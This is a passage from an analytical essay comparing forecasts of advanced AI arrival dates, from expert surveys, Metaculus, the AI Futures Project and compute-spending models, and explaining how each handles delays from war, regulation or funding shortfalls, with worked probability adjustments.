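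AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a combined forecast of 36.6 years, assuming that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". The survey question itself sets this condition. Almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Müller and Bostrom (2025) had already used the same condition when they polled experts in 2012 and 2013, as described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*.

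A nuclear war would clearly count as a major disruption of science. It is less clear whether the obstacles of 2026 would, because a credit squeeze or a ban on large training runs would not affect most of science. Some respondents may have allowed for these obstacles while others assumed they wouldn't happen, so the combined date may mix two kinds of forecast.

Respondents also had to "think feasibility, not adoption", according to the 2016 wording quoted in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). A law that only restricted how people use AI would therefore not change the date they were asked to forecast.

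The surveys are too sensitive to wording to reveal a delay of two or three years. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later than the date for all tasks. Yet a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. In 2016 the median answer for full automation of labour was 100 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Hardly any obstacle short of a permanent stop would delay advanced AI by as many years as the change of question moved the 2023 forecast.

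### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project expects much earlier dates. It is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario, estimates when a company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast assumes no catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no significant supply chain disruption, and "no government or self-imposed slowdown".

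Lifland and Jurkovic also published "all-things-considered" dates, which were supposed to take geopolitics and macroeconomics into account. Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028, but his overall median was 2030. Jurkovic's models both gave 2027, and his overall median was 2028. Lifland later explained that he had moved his date back because of unknown problems with the model, so his extra two to three years are probably not an allowance for outside obstacles. The assumption of no slowdown also appears at the top of the forecast, with no exception for the overall dates.

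In the second model, Lifland and Jurkovic had already allowed for a shortage of money, but not for war or regulation. They assumed that compute would grow half as fast from 2029, because companies without a superhuman coder would find it hard to keep raising their investment.

By 2026 the project was forecasting a slightly different milestone, the *Automated Coder*, an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It didn't mention whether these dates allowed for a slowdown.

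Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead cleared this up in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their forecasts now assume that AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". They admitted that their supplementary material had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but they had not thought much about the issue and some of them had assumed the opposite. So forecasters' published descriptions of their dates do not always accurately reflect what the dates include.

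They decided not to estimate the likelihood of various slowdowns because they thought a conditional date would be more informative, so they give no overall date that accounts for those slowdowns. This makes sense for readers who are deciding whether to slow AI down. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out British policy for a similar reason, since officials are supposed to test policies against the scenarios. But someone choosing a career or lending money for 15 years needs a forecast that includes possible delays.

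The condition became less realistic two days after the August update, when OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. The AI Futures Project had not published a newer forecast by 24 November.

Its members do think about wars and government action. They run exercises in which players act out the race to superintelligence. According to the AI 2027 website, "sometimes Taiwan gets invaded" in these exercises and a few escalate to a world war, but most still end with superintelligence. The same page says major government intervention is unlikely before a company has automated research engineering. If that is right, leaving the obstacles out of a forecast changes its date for an Automated Coder much less than its date for superintelligence.

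Some forecasters named politics as a reason for later dates. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which contributed to the 2025 forecast, expected superhuman coders later than Lifland and Jurkovic did. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters attributes its later date to research bottlenecks, AI companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. In April 2026 he still considered all three real, but he doubted they would slow development very much and moved his own date from 2032 to 2031. He does not estimate how many years each one adds.

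AI companies' own predictions can be even vaguer. Redwood Research interpreted Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" as meaning a system that could automate nearly all remote scientific research at most companies if regulation did not prevent it, but Redwood had to infer the condition about regulation.

### Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build up a record of accuracy. Its main question about AGI is when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The question includes no assumption about war or regulation, so a ban that delayed the announcement by three years should move the forecast by three years. On 26 July 2026, the site's forecast was October 2032 for this question, based on about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for a "weakly general" system. Part of the four-year gap reflects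 robotics rather than intelligence as such, because the harder question requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

These are all-in forecasts in principle, but perhaps not fully in practice. Metaculus users may have given as little thought to wars and bans as the AI Futures Project had. They also have little incentive to include the worst disasters, because nobody would score their forecasts after a nuclear war. The July figures also predate the credit squeeze and the company pauses.

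A single date also doesn't show how much delay the forecasters expect. To measure that, one could ask them when AGI will arrive if there is a war over Taiwan by 2030, and when it will arrive if there isn't. The difference between their answers would be their estimate of how long the war would delay AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

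News reports could easily turn this into "experts expect AGI by 2050". But the experts' answers imply a lower chance than 50 percent:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

For the overall chance to be 50 percent, the panel's conditional forecast would have to be 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5 percent, a level it reaches some time after 2050. This calculation is rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

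The 2050 date can reflect a war that delays AGI by ten years, since AGI could still arrive before 2100. It leaves out a war that permanently ends advanced chipmaking, along with every case in which the technology proves too difficult. The survey result groups these cases together in the other 20 percent.

### Spending as an input

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast transformative AI by estimating when someone could afford to train it. Her report on *biological anchors* estimated the compute required by comparing AI with the human brain and with evolution. She then projected algorithmic progress, the price of computation, and how much a developer would spend on a single training run. She assumed this spending would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached 1 percent of US economic output. Her median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050.

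In such a model, if developers could raise only half as much for every run, they would reach each level of spending two years late. Advanced AI would be delayed by less than two years, because cheaper chips and better algorithms would partly make up for the lower spending.

Cotra's figure for 2025 was fairly accurate, at about twice what Bengio and colleagues gave for the largest training runs in early 2026. Her forecast has the cost of a run reaching $10 billion in about 2032. Bengio and colleagues give that amount as the top of their range for the next generation, so developers may soon spend more than she forecast. Total investment is already far larger than her figures might suggest, because she counted only a single training run and left out experiments, computing for customers and buildings. The five biggest spenders' annual spending on property and equipment is already about three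 times her ceiling for a run.

Other forecasters expected much less. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022, known as the XPT, in which experts and superforecasters predicted several of the same inputs. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* put their answers into a model by Epoch AI that also estimates when transformative AI will become affordable:

| | Epoch AI | XPT experts | XPT superforecasters |
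|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on a run | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 2.2 to 5.6-fold | 1.4 to 1.7-fold | 1.2 to 1.6-fold |
| Median arrival | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |

The superforecasters expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Even if spending then grew by 11 percent a year, the top of their range, it would reach only about $530 million in 2050. Developers had spent about that much on a run by early 2026. Epoch AI's range was also too low, since $60 million in 2023 growing by 91 percent a year comes to about $420 million in 2026. The late dates of 2052 and 2065 therefore rest on far lower AI spending than has actually occurred. They also rest on slower improvement in algorithms, so lower spending accounts for only part of the 16 to 29 extra years.

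Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 in which investors spend much more on AI once it can automate a noticeable share of work, and that money pays for more capable AI. His preferred settings gave AGI in about 2040. With more recent data on compute and algorithms, the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* says that owners of recently built infrastructure could obstruct such rapid growth by lobbying against technology that made it obsolete, and that workers displaced by the technology would join them. The review also expects dependence on Taiwan's chips to be an obstacle, but mainly for the following five years, until American factories catch up. That now looks too optimistic, because most of TSMC's capacity will probably still be in Taiwan in 2028.

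Epoch AI developed the idea further in *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy in which investment in compute automates work, raising output and leaving more to invest. Building up chips and other capital faster costs more, which keeps investment from jumping suddenly. With its median settings, the model reaches AGI in 2034, but Epoch AI warns that the results are not its forecasts.

Cotra and Davidson both described the supply of money with a smooth curve. A user can lower the curve to represent cautious investors, but it doesn't include the chance that lenders will suddenly withdraw, as some did in October 2026. A forecast that uses spending as an input can therefore appear to account for funding and still badly overestimate or underestimate it.

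### Why the dates cannot be compared

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Treatment of obstacles | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply | Assumes no major disruption of science; ignores adoption | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Unclear at the time; since August, assumes no slowdown | 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2030 (Lifland) |
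| Metaculus, July 2026 | A publicly announced general AI, with robotics | Includes all of them in principle | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | Includes delays, but assumes AGI before 2100 | 2050 (experts) |
| Cotra, 2020 | Affordable training of transformative AI | Assumes a path for spending | About 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI able to do all cognitive work | Spending rises as AI succeeds | About 2040 |

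Lifland's date is about two years earlier than Metaculus's. The difference could come from wars and bans, robotics, the time between building a system and announcing it, or a different view of how fast AI is improving. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which. The AI Impacts and Forecasting Research Institute dates look close together, but the first excludes major disruptions and the second includes many of them.

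Subtracting a forecast date that leaves out the obstacles from one that includes them measures the expected delay only if both forecasts describe the same milestone and come from the same people at the same time. The AI Futures Project could produce such a pair but has chosen not to.

### Turning a conditional forecast into an all-in one

Readers can instead adjust a forecast for obstacles themselves. Halstead's forecast in the August update is convenient for this because it gives probabilities for two dates. His model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent, still assuming that nothing holds development back.

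Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a war or a ban freezes progress for five years, starting immediately. With a five-year delay, the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035 equals the undelayed chance by January 2030, which is 60 percent. The all-in forecast for 2035 is:

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.76

If the freeze happens, there is no chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, so the all-in forecast for that date is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. The risk of a freeze lowers the January 2030 forecast by 12 percentage points and the later one by only 4.

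The result also depends on when the freeze begins, because it cannot delay something that has already arrived. If it begins in January 2028, and there is a 30 percent chance that an Automated Coder exists by then, the forecast for 2030 falls only to 54 percent. A permanent stop is different, since waiting longer doesn't help:

| Assumption | By January 2030 | By January 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| No outside obstacle | 60% | 80% |
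| 20% chance of a five-year freeze, starting immediately | 48% | 76% |
| The same freeze, starting in January 2028 | 54% | 76% |
| 20% chance of an immediate five-year freeze and 5% chance of an immediate permanent stop | 45% | 72% |

The 20 and 5 percent figures are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own. A five-year freeze is severe. It is longer than any company pause so far and about as long as it might take to replace destroyed chip factories. The lasting delay could be shorter than the freeze if developers caught up afterwards.

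The size of such an adjustment depends on what the original forecast already includes. The AI Futures Project's model allows for compute growth to slow as investment and chip production reach their limits. Adding the full effect of a funding shortage to Halstead's figures would therefore count part of the delay twice. His figures don't include a war over Taiwan or a ban on large training runs, so the full effect of either can be added.
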